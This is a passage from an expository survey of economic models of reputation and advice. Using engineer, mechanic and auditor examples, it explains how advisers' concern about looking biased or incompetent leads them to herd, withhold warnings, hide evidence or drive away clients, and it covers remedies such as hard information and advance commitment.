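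Scharfstein and Stein thought that herding required this correlation between smart managers. *Herd Behavior and Investment: Comment* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2000) showed that it doesn't, except in a knife-edge case. In the pump example, suppose that half of all engineers are right 90% of the time and half are right 60% of the time, so an engineer who doesn't know her own ability expects to be right 75% of the time. The manager initially thinks a fault is 60% likely. A first engineer warns, which raises the probability to 82%. A second engineer inspects the pump independently and sees no fault. The two findings together bring her estimate back to 60%, so she warns because a warning is still more likely to be proved right. If the manager had started at exactly 50%, the second engineer would have been indifferent. Scharfstein and Stein's assumptions about the signals amounted to choosing that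 50% starting point.

When an adviser fears looking incompetent, no message is suspect in itself. She wants to be proved right, and her reputation improves when she is, whereas in Morris's model a true warning can damage it. The listener's prior belief is what distorts her report. *Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) works out when an adviser who cares only about seeming able will tell the truth. With two states and two messages, she will do so only if the prior probability of the hazard lies between 1 − γ and γ, or between 25% and 75% when γ = 0.75. Outside this range, the only equilibrium is babbling.

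The problem is worse with finer reports. Suppose the manager expects wear of 40 on some scale, the engineer's gauge shows 70, and the gauge and the prior expectation deserve equal weight. The true figure is then most likely to be about 55. If the manager believes she reports raw readings, she will look more accurate by reporting 55 than 70, because extreme readings look like noise. Once he allows for this, she has a reason to shade her report again, so exact reporting can't be an equilibrium. In the version with a bell-shaped prior, there is always an equilibrium in which she says only whether the reading was above or below 40. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that full honesty is impossible for almost all prior beliefs when signals are continuous and informative about ability. The manager's beliefs are still right on average, but they are less precise than hers.

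Which way the adviser shades her report depends on what the listener expects to hear. If he expects her best estimate instead of her raw reading, and she knows how able she is, she will want to exaggerate to look more able, since able people trust their own readings more and so hold more extreme views.

Recent papers reach different conclusions about how far the listener can undo the distortion that reputation causes. In *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026), a judge actively chooses between a true expert and a quack. Truth-telling by the expert is then a robust feature of equilibrium, so choosing one's advisers can cancel the incentive to herd. *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* is less encouraging. Proposals from experts with better reputations are more likely to be carried out, and the outcome then reveals the expert's ability. Experts in this model avoid risky proposals,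 though an organisation can adjust how often they make them by changing the reward for success. *Paying for Failure in Expert Advice* (2025) gives the adviser no bias and a stake proportional to the organisation's. Any remaining distortion must come from reputation, so the model cleanly tests whether aligned interests are enough.

### A rare hazard

Both fears can lead an adviser to withhold the same warning, and their effect is strongest when the hazard is rare. Suppose one pump in ten is faulty, the engineer's inspection is wrong a quarter of the time, and she sees a fault. Because most pumps are sound, the chance that this one is faulty is only 25%. That is still two and a half times the chance the manager started with, and if a burst pump would kill somebody, he would very much want to hear her warning.

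If the manager doubts only the engineer's ability, and the mix of engineers is the same as above, being right raises the probability that she is able from 50% to 60%, and being wrong lowers it to 20%. For the case where he doubts only her motives, we set r to 0.8 and assume that biased engineers always warn. The table shows what she can expect after seeing a fault, when he believes that good engineers are honest.

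| Her report | Expected probability that she is able | Expected r |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 30% | 0.56 |
| Reassurance | 50% | 1 |

An engineer with both worries has two reasons to pass the pump. The first is that it is probably sound, and the second is that only good engineers pass pumps. The rarity of the hazard also strengthens the second reason. When half of all pumps were faulty, more warnings came true, so she could expect r to be about 0.69 after a warning. She now keeps quiet, and the manager loses the only clue to a 25% risk.

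In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, the adviser cares only about her reputation, so she stays completely silent. Morris's good adviser also wants the right decision, so she might still speak if today's decision about the pump mattered enough.

The two fears have opposite effects when people already expect the hazard. Suppose that four in five pumps are faulty and the engineer sees no fault. The pump is still 57% likely to be faulty. If she worries about seeming incompetent, she will warn despite her own finding, because a warning is more likely to prove right. If she worries about seeming biased, she will reassure. This difference suggests a way to tell which fear affects a real profession. If advisers begin to warn freely once a danger becomes conventional wisdom, without learning anything new, they were probably afraid of looking foolish. If they still avoid the warning after everyone else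 expects the danger, suspicion about their motives is a better explanation.

### Gaining by saying the suspect thing

In the model of Chen and Ishida (2014), *Careerist Experts and Political Incorrectness*, a good adviser may send the suspect message when she knows it to be false, purely to improve her reputation. The popular view that people who pride themselves on being politically incorrect must mean what they say can therefore be wrong. That view assumes that the suspect message always hurts the speaker.

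This can't happen with only two decisions. Any gain in reputation from a false warning would tempt the biased engineer even more, since she also likes the warning's effect on the load. She would always warn, and the gain would vanish. Chen and Ishida therefore add a third decision and a third kind of adviser, an honest one who always reports what she sees. The good adviser shares the listener's aims but will lie to advance them. All three kinds know the true state.

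Suppose that the first pump is sound and that good engineers always warn at this stage, while honest engineers reassure. A biased engineer can imitate either group, but she gains more by imitating the honest one, because at the second decision the manager believes an honest engineer but no longer believes a good one. She therefore usually reassures, so most of the engineers who warn are good. A good engineer gives up her influence over the first two pumps in exchange for an excellent reputation at the third.

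The equilibrium exists if honest advisers are common enough and the third decision matters enough. It also depends on an assumption that the listener can gain without limit from acting on a true warning. In the example that Chen and Ishida use to study welfare, the listener's expected payoff from the last decision is

x₃ ÷ [8(1 − λ)]

where x₃ is the weight of that decision and λ is the probability that the adviser is either good or honest. Raising λ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies this payoff by ten. With so much to gain from near-certainty, the listener can come out ahead even though the first piece of advice was a lie. Few listeners have payoffs of this shape, so the model is better evidence that such behaviour is possible than that it is common. It does show that bluntness can be a career strategy.

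A more familiar reason for experts to go against the crowd is to look clever, and it applies even when nobody suspects them of bias. Chen and Ishida cite work by Levy and by Avery and Chevalier in which talented experts do this because less talented ones wouldn't dare to.

### When the listener gains from lies

In *Good Lies*, Pavesi and Scotti let the listener doubt both the adviser's ability and her integrity. The adviser keeps or loses her job after the first decision. Their unbiased adviser cares only about her fee, not about the decision itself.

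In Pavesi and Scotti's model, if advisers care enough about being rehired, an equilibrium exists in which all of them tell the truth, including the biased ones, because the listener keeps those who prove right. Strong concern for reputation had the opposite effect in Morris's model, and Pavesi and Scotti conclude that honesty collapses there because the listener is unsure of only one thing about the adviser. That may be too hopeful as a general lesson, since other equilibria exist alongside the truthful one, and *Anonymous Accountability* cites an earlier paper by the same two authors for the finding that combining a reputation for ability with a conflict of interest can make truth-telling harder.

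Universal honesty also has a drawback for the listener, who learns nothing about advisers' integrity when the biased and unbiased ones behave alike. Suppose that 80% of engineers are unbiased, that half of each group are right 90% of the time and half 60%, and that the manager replaces anyone who proves wrong. If everyone is honest today, he gets 75% of today's pumps right, and 80% of the engineers he keeps are unbiased. If the biased ones always warn today, he gets 70% right, but 86% of those he keeps are unbiased. At the last decision, biased engineers always warn in either case, and he is right 72.8% of the time if they also lied today and 71.8% if they were honest. The lies lower his accuracy by five percentage points now and raise it by one later, so he should prefer them only if the later decision matters more than five times as much.

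Pavesi and Scotti find that when most experts are well informed, lying by biased advisers improves the listener's later choice of adviser, because he has little to learn about ability. A listener who cares about future advice may even prefer advisers who care less about being rehired, because their bias shows sooner.

Lies by *unbiased* advisers are harder to defend. If the unbiased adviser distorts her reports while the biased one tells the truth, the listener never makes better choices later. But Pavesi and Scotti illustrate a more extreme case with a patient who plans to change doctors if his current one recommends a treatment she would profit from. An unbiased doctor then never recommends it, even when the patient needs it. A biased doctor sometimes does, for the profit, and loses the patient. This is political correctness in Morris's sense. It serves some patients better than honest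 advice because it exposes biased doctors, provided that later consultations matter much more than this one. Patients who need the treatment now, though, suffer when an unbiased doctor withholds it.

### How hard the adviser looks

In the models so far, the adviser gets her information for free. In *Reputational Concern with Endogenous Information Acquisition*, Xu (2011) lets her choose how much to find out before she speaks. A good adviser acquires better information only if she cares moderately about her reputation.

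Suppose a thorough inspection raises accuracy from 75% to 90% but imposes a loss of 0.10 on the engineer, on the same scale as the manager's loss. If the manager is certain that she is good, the inspection would reduce the expected loss by 0.0975. This is slightly less than her own loss from inspecting, so she takes only a quick look, and the manager's expected loss is 0.1875.

Now let r be 0.8, so that one engineer in five is biased and always warns. A true warning damages an unbiased engineer's reputation less than a false one does, which gives her a second reason to be accurate. If she values a rise in r from 0 to 1 at 0.5, the thorough inspection is worthwhile for her, and the manager's expected loss falls to about 0.143. He is better off because he suspects some engineers of bias, which can't happen in Morris's model, where the adviser's accuracy is fixed.

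If she values the same rise in reputation at 1, the benefit disappears. She does better to pass every pump, so she has no use for a better inspection. A strong fear of seeming biased can therefore do damage before anyone has anything to hide. A manager might later find proof that his engineers were concealing nothing, but only because they had stopped looking for problems.

Xu finds that the biased engineer's effort depends on whether the manager can see how much work she did. If he can, she also carries out the thorough inspection, to avoid giving herself away, and then warns regardless of the result. If he can't, she skips the thorough inspection. The good engineer makes the same choice either way. Letting the engineer set the load herself doesn't help, because her choice would reveal her motives. Accuracy would then no longer protect her reputation, and she might go back to the quick look.

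## The honest mechanic whom nobody hires: how an advice market collapses

In the models so far, the manager always hears the engineer's next report, however little he trusts her, and an all-clear can restore her reputation. In *Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003), the listener can leave. The adviser is a car mechanic, and his desire to look good destroys all the value that he and his customers could have shared.

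### A mechanic and a line of motorists

The mechanic stays in business indefinitely and meets a new motorist each period. Her car needs either a tune-up or a new engine, with equal probability, and only he can tell which. Before he looks at the car, she has to decide whether to hire him. If she does, he chooses the repair.

The motorist gains u from the right repair and loses w from the wrong one, where w is larger than u. We can use u = 1 and w = 2. If she stays away, she gets 0. A good mechanic gets the same payoffs as his customer, so he has no wish to cheat anyone. A biased mechanic replaces every engine. Motorists think 1% of mechanics are biased, so r starts at 0.99. They can look up every repair a mechanic has done, but not whether the cars needed it, and each motorist cares only about her own car.

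If motorists couldn't see the mechanic's record, they would all hire him. A good mechanic would do the right repair every time, a biased one would be right half the time, and a motorist would gain 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.985 on average. The trouble starts when motorists can learn about him from his record.

### Eight engines in a row

Suppose good mechanics repair honestly, which means replacing half of the engines they see, while biased mechanics replace all of them. Each new engine then doubles the odds that the mechanic is biased. A tune-up raises r, the probability that the mechanic is good, to 1, because a biased mechanic never does one.

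A motorist who expects good mechanics to work honestly hires a mechanic as long as her expected payoff, r × 1 − (1 − r) × 0.5, is at least zero, where r is the probability that he is good rather than biased. She therefore leaves when r falls below 1/3.

| Engines in a row | Reputation r | Does the next motorist hire him? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | yes |
| 2 | 0.96 | yes |
| 4 | 0.86 | yes |
| 6 | 0.61 | yes |
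| 7 | 0.44 | yes |
| 8 | 0.28 | no |

This looks like a reasonable way to catch biased mechanics. It would take only eight cars, and a good mechanic would lose his business only if his first eight all needed engines, which happens to one good mechanic in 256.

But a good mechanic who has replaced seven engines may find that the eighth car needs one too. If he replaces the engine, r falls to 0.28 and nobody hires him again. If he cares enough about later customers, he does a useless tune-up instead. This customer suffers, but the tune-up proves that he isn't biased, so he can serve everyone after her properly.

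The eighth motorist can work out that a good mechanic will now give her a tune-up whatever her car needs, while a biased one will replace her engine regardless. Either way he is right half the time and she loses 0.5 on average, so she stays away even if she is fairly sure that he is good. A mechanic who has replaced seven engines therefore gets no more customers. A mechanic who has replaced six is then in the same position, so the seventh motorist stays away as well. The same reasoning applies to each earlier motorist, back to the first, who has r = 0.99 and still doesn't hire him.

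The market would still collapse if motorists were less suspicious. If one mechanic in a million were biased, it would take 21 engine replacements in a row to drive motorists away instead of eight, which would only add 13 steps to the argument.

### How patient the mechanic has to be

The mechanic's patience is measured by δ, a number between 0 and 1. He values a payoff at the next visit at δ times the same payoff today. Wolitzky derives the necessary patience for a version of the model in which motorists always hire a mechanic once they know he is good. With payoffs scaled so that a gain of u at every visit is worth u overall, the useless tune-up beats the honest engine when

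(1 − δ)(−w) + δu > (1 − δ)u + δ × 0

The left side is a wrong repair today followed by a career of right ones, and the right side is one right repair followed by nothing. Rearranging gives

δ > (u + w) ÷ (2u + w)

With u = 1 and w = 2, the threshold is 0.75. The tune-up lowers his payoff today by 3, from 1 to −2, and earns him 1 at each later visit. It is worth doing if all later visits together count more than three times as much as today's. If w were 10, the threshold would be 0.92.

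The countdown assumed that good mechanics are honest until the last moment, but the proof doesn't need that assumption. Suppose there is a lowest reputation at which a motorist would hire him. She will hire him only if a good mechanic is likely enough to do the right repair, so he must sometimes replace engines, and a new engine then lowers r by more than a negligible amount. Close to the lowest reputation, a new engine would push r below the level at which anyone hires him. A good mechanic with δ above the threshold would rather do a tune-up, so he would never replace an engine there, and the motorist wouldn't hire him. There can be no such lowest reputation, so nobody ever hires him. Wolitzky notes that the same is true if the biased mechanic likes replacing engines and plans ahead, rather than replacing them automatically.

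### When even a proven mechanic struggles for work

Motorists might not always hire a mechanic they know to be good. Each one stays away if she expects bad work, and he may as well do bad work if he expects that no future customers will care. This is bad for everyone, but it can be an equilibrium. It also weakens a mechanic's incentive to clear his name with a useless tune-up, since he would gain little by clearing it. Some motorists may then hire him early on.

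Without the condition, for any fixed chance of bias above zero, a good mechanic's best average equilibrium payoff falls to zero as δ approaches 1. This *bad reputation result* means that a small chance of bias can destroy nearly all the value of a long-lived adviser's service.

We can calculate how little business can survive. After seven engines, a good mechanic will replace an eighth only if clearing his name would be worth at most three right repairs to him over the rest of his career. His prospects at this point are therefore worth 1 if the next car needs an engine and at most 1 + 3 = 4 if it needs a tune-up, which averages to at most 2.5. The same reasoning adds at most another 2.5 for each step back, and there are eight steps. So if good mechanics do honest work whenever somebody hires them, a mechanic who starts with r = 0.99 has a career worth no more than 20 right repairs, compared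 with 1,000 for an untroubled career when δ = 0.999.

The result is much harsher than Morris's babbling result. The engineer had an endless supply of pumps, so she could count on restoring her reputation with the next sound one. The mechanic could restore his with the next car that needs a tune-up, but a customer has to bring it to him. Once motorists stay away, later motorists learn nothing more about him, so his reputation stays as it was when the last customer left.

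Mechanics do find work, so at least one of the assumptions must fail in the real market for car repairs. Finding out which assumptions the result depends on is more useful than treating the result as a forecast.

### Which services are exposed

In *When is reputation bad?*, Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2008) identify the features that the mechanic's trade shares with other services. Clients can decline to take part, and if they do, they don't see what the adviser would have done. They take part only if they think *friendly actions* are likely enough. *Bad signals* are most likely when the adviser behaves as a biased one would, but friendly actions sometimes produce them too. *Temptations* are actions that make every bad signal less likely and every other signal more likely, although they don't help the client.

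A 2004 working version of the paper applies the same scheme to a teacher and a stockbroker.

| | Mechanic | Teacher | Stockbroker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying away | not hiring him | not taking the class | not paying for advice |
| Friendly action | honest repairs | teaching well and leaving the evaluations alone | honest reports on the economy |
| Bad signal | a new engine | a poor evaluation | "times are good" |
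| Temptation | a tune-up for every car | teaching badly and rigging the evaluations | saying that times are bad when they are good |

The problem also arises outside advice, as in Ely and colleagues' example of a teacher who has no private knowledge that students need. A well-taught class produces good evaluations 90% of the time and a badly taught one 10% of the time, while rigged evaluations are always good. A good teacher who has had a run of bad luck is tempted to rig the next set. But then he has no reason to make the effort to teach well, and students who foresee this don't enrol.

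Whether the theorem applies to the stockbroker depends on how much work it takes to prepare a report before any client arrives. If assembling convincing evidence of bad times in a boom takes more work than writing an honest report, the temptation no longer fits the definition, and the theorem doesn't apply.

One of their results covers services whose quality clients can't observe directly. The adviser chooses how much of something to do, doing more makes one of two public signals more likely, and clients decide only whether to take part. This is a bad reputation game exactly when clients would stay away at either extreme. If clients want as much effort as possible, an adviser who tries to look different from a lazy one works harder, and clients benefit, as they did from the firm in Mailath and Samuelson's survey. But motorists want some engines replaced and not all of them, so a mechanic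 who tries to look different from one who replaces too many can end up replacing too few.

### What later clients can see

In Ely and Välimäki's model, motorists see only which repairs were made. Ely and colleagues show that also letting motorists see whether those repairs worked doesn't remove the problem as long as some doubt remains.

Suppose a car runs only if it got the repair it needed, everyone can see whether it runs, and a good mechanic's diagnosis is wrong once in a hundred times. A biased mechanic replaces every engine, and half the time this fails to fix the car. A good mechanic replaces half as many engines, and only 1% of those replacements fail, so one failure multiplies the odds of bias by 100. A successful replacement still raises the odds, but only by a factor of 1.01, because a biased mechanic never misses a car that needs a new engine. It would take more than 500 successful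 replacements in a row to drive motorists away, compared with eight before. But a mechanic at the edge would still lose his business by replacing one more engine, and the argument still runs backwards from there. If motorists always hire a mechanic they know to be good, he still needs a patience of about 0.75 to prefer the useless tune-up.

If diagnosis and outcomes were both perfect, replacing an engine would leave r unchanged whenever it fixed the car, so a good mechanic could replace as many engines as his customers needed. This exception resembles Morris's for perfect inspections and is just as fragile.

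The mathematics may exaggerate the danger, though. A chain of reasoning with more than 500 steps is a lot to expect of motorists. In the general version, which doesn't assume that a proven mechanic always gets work, the upper limit on his earnings also becomes very loose when each engine reveals so little. The limit still goes to zero for an extremely patient mechanic, but it may not meaningfully restrict the earnings of one with an ordinary career. Good information about outcomes could therefore help in practice, even though the theorem still holds.

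Limiting what clients remember can also help, but it has a drawback. *Bad Reputation Under Bounded And Fading Memory*, a later paper on the mechanic game, considers motorists who see only recent repairs. Suppose they see the last seven, with the numbers above. Even seven engine replacements leave r at 0.44, so motorists always hire the mechanic. A good mechanic then has no reason to do anything but honest work, but motorists also never get rid of a biased one. The paper finds that a short memory avoids the collapse only by making reputation useless in this way, while a longer memory brings the collapse back. No length in between lets motorists learn something useful without tempting the mechanic to send harmful signals.

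### An auditor who can clear his name harmlessly

In another example from Ely and colleagues, an auditor faces a similar suspicion but keeps his clients. A company with two divisions, East and West, wants to hire him only if each division has at least a one in four chance of being audited. Some auditors are biased and always go to East. We might therefore expect a good auditor who has often gone to East to start choosing West to show he isn't biased, which would seem to deter the company.

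But everybody sees which division he audits, and no hidden diagnosis could make the choice wrong for this client. Suppose the chance of bias starts at 10%. The good auditor chooses at random, with odds that make the overall chance of an East audit, counting biased auditors too, three in four. Each East audit then raises the chance of bias by a third, and after four of them it is about 32%. At that point the good auditor can go to West for certain, which proves that he isn't biased. Before he goes, the company still sees a 32% chance that he is biased and will go to East, so both divisions face enough risk of an audit for it to hire him.

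The mechanic has no such moment, because when he is under most suspicion, the action that clears his name also makes his service worthless to the current customer. Ely and colleagues prove more generally that if later clients see the adviser's whole plan of action whenever somebody hires him, the game is never a bad reputation game. The mechanic's later customers would have to see what he would have done with either diagnosis, and they can't learn that from a list of repairs.

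### Mechanics who are honest whatever happens

Ely and Välimäki left out mechanics who always do the right repair, even when they lose their business by doing so. These mechanics are the counterparts of Mailath and Samuelson's firm that always works hard. One might expect adding them to save the market, since an ordinary good mechanic could then try to pass for one.

The market can survive if enough mechanics are honest by commitment. With a gain of 1 and a loss of 2, a motorist will hire as long as more than a third of mechanics are of this kind, whatever she expects from the rest. An ordinary good mechanic can then do a tune-up on the first car regardless of what it needs. The first motorist gets poor service, but she hires him anyway, and he has a clean record from then on. If more than two thirds of mechanics are biased, however, nobody hires any of them.

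Between these extremes, the result depends on the proportions, and it gets worse in a surprising way as bias becomes rarer. Ely and colleagues give a formula for how common the committed mechanics can be while their theorem still guarantees the collapse. With the payoffs used here, it gives these limits:

| Chance that a mechanic is biased | Collapse guaranteed if committed honest mechanics are no more common than |
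|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.6 in 100 |
| 1 in a million | 8 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 54 in a billion |

So when both kinds are very rare, an extremely patient mechanic can lose his trade even if committed mechanics outnumber biased ones many times over. By the time he is close to losing his customers, he has replaced many engines in a row. Each replacement has made bias more likely relative to honesty of any kind, so a motorist who still thinks he may be honest mostly has the ordinary, temptable sort in mind. Between those figures and one third, the theorem doesn't apply, and some equilibria may be good.

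These results imply that a few people who would tell the truth whatever the consequences do not protect a profession in which most members are honest but also care about having clients next year.

### Buying a good name, and fearing something worse

A mechanic who could show he was good without doing a wrong repair would not need the useless tune-up. Ely and colleagues consider a version of the model in which he can give the customer money along with the repair. In this example, a gift of at least 0.5 makes up for the risk of a wrong repair, so she will come whatever he does to the car. Good mechanics give the money at the first visit and biased ones don't, so motorists hire the good ones from then on.

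They add that a gift too small to do this would leave the problem in place. That seems to require that some biased mechanics also give money, because if none did, even a small gift would show that a mechanic was good. A biased mechanic who profits from unnecessary engine replacements could surely afford a small gift, so an effective gift has to cost him more than his later profits are worth.

The market also collapses only if losing his clients is the worst thing that can happen to the adviser. In one abstract example, bad work done to clear his name sometimes leaves a trace that honest work never leaves, and clients who see the trace can punish him more severely than by refusing to hire him. He gets 1 when they take part, 0 when they stay away and −2 when they punish him. Fear of the punishment keeps him from doing the bad work, so clients can trust him at the start, though they may still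 leave after a long run of bad luck. This remedy would not work for the mechanic, because clients cannot tell a useless tune-up from a necessary one.

### Clients who come back

The eighth motorist would help later motorists by hiring the mechanic, because if he did a tune-up, they would know that he was good. But she would bear the whole cost of the test and get none of the benefit, so she doesn't hire him.

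Ely and Välimäki show that the market's collapse can be avoided when all parties have long-run objectives, because a client who expects to come back can treat a bad repair as an investment. Suppose the owner of a large fleet of cars and a patient mechanic both understand that the first repair is a test, which a good mechanic will pass by doing a tune-up whatever the car needs. The owner loses 0.5 on the first car. With probability 0.99, the mechanic passes, and the owner gains 1 on every later car. The test is worthwhile if all his later cars together matter more than about half as much as the first. It works on a biased mechanic who replaces every engine without thinking. A biased mechanic who planned ahead would also do a tune-up on the first car, so the owner would have to keep watching him.

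Having long-lived clients does not always prevent the collapse. In *(Bad) reputation in relational contracting*, Deb, Mitchell and Pai (2022) find a similar collapse in a different game where both sides are long-lived. In one of their examples, a scientist at a drug company can recommend expensive trials. A good scientist sometimes has an idea that is sure to work, sometimes has one that is unlikely to work, and often has none. A bad scientist never has a workable idea. Both want to keep the company's support for as long as possible, and only a successful trial proves that a scientist is good.

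If the company knew that the scientist was good, it could support her permanently and she would recommend only the sure ideas. When it has any doubt, she is tempted to try the long shots, because one success would prove that she is good and the company pays for the failures. Suppose the company gave her a single period to produce a success, let her gamble, and trusted her completely if she succeeded. In Deb and colleagues' model, if the company would lose by doing this, it never supports her at all, even when it is almost certain that she is good. This holds no matter how patient she is, as long as a scientist who has just proved herself can expect at least some further support.

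That last condition matters as much here as it did for the mechanic. Deb and colleagues find that the relationship can work if both sides agree to end it as soon as the scientist proves herself. She then has less to gain from proof and less reason to take risks to get it. They use this to defend term limits for politicians. Limits can improve policy because they remove good politicians as well as bad ones, so a politician has less reason to try a risky policy just to look capable. The drawback is that the public loses each proven politician when he would be most useful.

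### When the service is a warning

Unlike a motorist, who has to live with what the mechanic does to her car, someone who hears a warning can ignore it. A biased adviser who warns about everything therefore does no harm to a listener who has learned to disregard her. The audience has a reason to stop listening only when listening takes money or time, for example to pay a fee, fund an inspection or read the report.

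This makes a large difference in the pump example, where half of all pumps are faulty, the engineer is right three times in four and biased engineers always warn. Suppose each inspection costs the manager 0.03, on the same scale as his losses. If good engineers are honest, an engineer's advice is worth 0.0625 × r ÷ (2 − r) to him, which exceeds the fee only if r is above about 0.65.

Suppose a good engineer with r = 0.7 finds a fault. If she warns her client, r falls to 0.64 even if the warning proves true, and he stops consulting her. If she falsely reassures him, his expected loss today rises by about 0.24, but r rises to 1. He will then consult her about every later pump and gain 0.0325 each time after paying the fee. If she expects to inspect at least eight more pumps of equal importance, lying leaves him better off overall. Without the fee, she told the truth however many pumps lay ahead.

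The manager can foresee the lie, just as the motorists foresaw the useless tune-up. He has no reason to pay for a reassurance that every good engineer would give, so he stops asking at r = 0.7 as well. The same reasoning then rules out asking at the next value of r, and so on. If the later pumps together matter more than about eight times as much as today's, and if he would always consult an engineer he knew to be good, he never asks her, however small his initial doubt. He then runs every pump with only his initial odds to go on.

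An audience can avoid a warning in several ways, and some conceal more than others. If people stop asking, the adviser may still be able to volunteer advice, and a well-timed all-clear could restore her reputation. If they stop reading, she can keep publishing, and a later reader can find the times in her record when she said there was no danger. If they stop funding the inspections, she has nothing to publish and is in much the same position as the mechanic without customers.

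The collapse also depends on every customer leaving. A motorist who would lose only 0.5 from a wrong repair, instead of 2, would gain 0.25 on average even from a mechanic she knew to be biased, so she would always hire him. With a few customers like her, an honest mechanic would still get cars that needed tune-ups, and the others could see his record and come back. A warner with one steady reader or funder can likewise restore her reputation by honestly reporting that there is no danger, if the people who left can find out about it.

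## When the adviser has proof: hard information, advance commitment and other repairs

So far the engineer has been able to tell the manager that the pump is cracked, but not to show him the crack. Once she has an ultrasound scan, his suspicion ought to matter much less, because the scan shows the same crack whoever presents it. Economists call such evidence *hard information*, meaning that the adviser can hide it but can't forge it.

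Older work on hard information is encouraging. It mostly deals with people like sellers, who always want buyers to think better of their goods. A buyer who sees no test result suspects the seller is hiding a bad one, so a seller with a decent result shows it. *Evidence and Skepticism in Verifiable Disclosure Games*, summarised on Daniel Rappoport's Chicago Booth page, adds that listeners are more sceptical of an incomplete disclosure the more evidence they expect the sender to have.

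But unlike the seller, the engineer can look better by staying silent. In *Self-Censorship of Hard Information*, Orzach (2025) gives Morris's adviser evidence that can't be faked and finds that the adviser may still withhold it.

### Who would have gone looking?

Suppose 80 engineers in 100 are good, so each engineer's reputation, r, starts at 0.8. A usable scan proves whether a pump is faulty. Good engineers get one for 20% of pumps, and biased engineers, who try harder, get one for 60%. If everyone who has a scan shows it, 16 good engineers and 12 biased ones show scans, and showing one lowers an engineer's reputation to 16/28, or 0.57. If we swap the rates, 48 good engineers and 4 biased ones show scans, and showing one raises the engineer's reputation to 0.92.

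The manager learns about the engineer's motives from the fact that she has a picture of the crack, not from what the picture shows. In Morris's model, a true warning stopped damaging the sender's reputation once inspections were perfect. Here a true warning still does damage even though the evidence is perfect, because one kind of engineer has evidence more often than the other.

Orzach's opening example is Roland Fryer, an economist who says that Harvard faculty advised him not to publish data showing no racial disparities in police use of high-level force, because doing so would ruin his career. Other researchers could have checked the data, but Orzach suggests that people might still ask what kind of researcher would go looking for that result, since a biased one would be keener to find it. Fryer's account doesn't establish that his colleagues reasoned this way. Orzach cites theoretical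 work by Inderst and Ottaviani to support the general idea that bias makes people search harder. In that work, a financial adviser who earns large commissions has a stronger incentive to gather information.

### A fault that everyone wants fixed and nobody reports

Suppose two pumps in five are faulty, and the manager can only run the line or stop it. He stops it if a fault is more likely than not, so with no news he keeps it running. A good engineer gets 1 if the manager decides correctly and 0 if he doesn't. A biased engineer gets 2 whenever the line stops. Each also gets her image weight times r, so with an image weight of 3, going from being seen as certainly biased to certainly good is worth as much to a good engineer as three correct decisions.

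If engineers report every fault they can prove, one who says nothing ends up with r at about 0.83, and one who shows a proven fault ends up at 0.57. Hiding the proof therefore leaves a good engineer's r 0.26 higher, but she gives up one correct decision. She hides it if her image weight is above about 3.9. Once good engineers hide their proofs, only a biased engineer would show one, so showing it would reduce r to zero. At that image weight, even a biased engineer hides her proof to avoid this loss. Nobody reports the fault, and the manager decides correctly 60% of the time instead of 71%.

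Orzach's Lemma 1 gives the general result. For any chance of a fault below one half and any starting reputation, there is a range of search success rates for which the line never stops in any equilibrium once the image weight exceeds some finite level. The result requires good advisers to obtain proof less often than biased ones. The proof of the lemma also uses success rates low enough that the manager keeps the line running when he hears nothing. If engineers usually had proof and showed only the reassuring kind, he would read silence as a sign of a fault.

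Orzach points out that this is odd, because when the pump is faulty, the good adviser, the biased adviser and the listener all want the same decision, and the evidence for it exists.

The figure of 3.9 is also the most optimistic. If the manager assumes that anyone who shows proof is biased, silence is already an equilibrium above an image weight of 2.5. Between 2.5 and 3.9, the same engineers might report everything or nothing, depending on what he expects of them.

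When the manager can fine-tune his spending, good advisers may hide only proof that he should spend more. Orzach's Lemma 2 covers cases like the earlier maintenance example, where wear was equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1 and the manager wanted his spending to match it. If biased advisers have proof sufficiently more often and image weights are high enough, every adviser hides any proof that would make the manager spend more than he would on hearing nothing. There is always an equilibrium in which good advisers still show him any proof that he should spend less. Because he allows for the hidden proof, for very high image weights and the rates above he spends about 0.56 when he hears nothing, compared with 0.50 if engineers never reported, but he still can't tell a badly worn pump from one that nobody managed to scan.

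### What makes proof respectable

Orzach's Proposition 1 sets out when the listener learns everything that his adviser knows. It assumes that a biased adviser with no concern for her reputation would hide some finding that matters to the decision. Under that assumption:

- The listener does as well as if he had the adviser's evidence himself, in the equilibrium he likes best, only if good advisers obtain evidence strictly more often than biased ones and the image weight is above a finite threshold. Both conditions together are also enough.
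- If good advisers obtain evidence at least as often as biased ones, there is always an equilibrium in which good advisers show everything, whatever the image weight.
- If good advisers obtain evidence less often, then for some preferences a high enough image weight destroys all communication.

(The introduction to the May 2025 draft gives the condition on who finds evidence the wrong way round. The proposition and its proof both require the good adviser to find it more often.)

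The assumption fails in the example above, because a biased engineer gains nothing by hiding a scan from a manager who runs the line anyway. To apply the proposition, suppose instead that four pumps in five are faulty, so he stops the line unless somebody proves that the pump is sound. A biased engineer would now like to hide such a proof. If good engineers find evidence 60% of the time and biased ones 20%, and everyone is expected to show it, hiding a scan lowers r from 0.92 to 0.67. A biased engineer hands over the proof once her image weight is above about 7.8, so a strong concern for reputation helps the manager here. With the original rates, no image weight would be high enough, because hiding the scan would both stop the line and improve her reputation.

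So whether proof hurts an adviser's reputation depends on which kind of adviser usually looks for it. A plant could require every engineer to scan every pump. If biased and unbiased engineers then obtained usable scans equally often, having one would no longer make an engineer look biased. The plant would have to pay for many scans of sound pumps, and biased engineers could still hide some results unless someone kept a log of every scan.

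The success rates may also worsen on their own. Orzach holds them fixed, though he notes that concern for reputation may discourage people from discovering things. Suppose good engineers came to see scanning as something only troublemakers do, and their success rate fell from 20% to 10%. Showing a scan would then lower r to 0.40 instead of 0.57, giving the remaining good engineers even less reason to scan.

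### Deciding before the result is known

An engineer can hide a scan after she has seen it. *Advance commitment* removes that option because it requires her, before she knows the result, to make a visible, binding choice of what she will disclose.

Suppose each engineer must file a disclosure policy before she scans, and the manager assumes that anyone who commits to less than full disclosure is biased. There is always an equilibrium in which good advisers commit to showing everything (Orzach, Lemma 3). They hid the scan before because they wanted to look unbiased, and they now promise to show it for the same reason.

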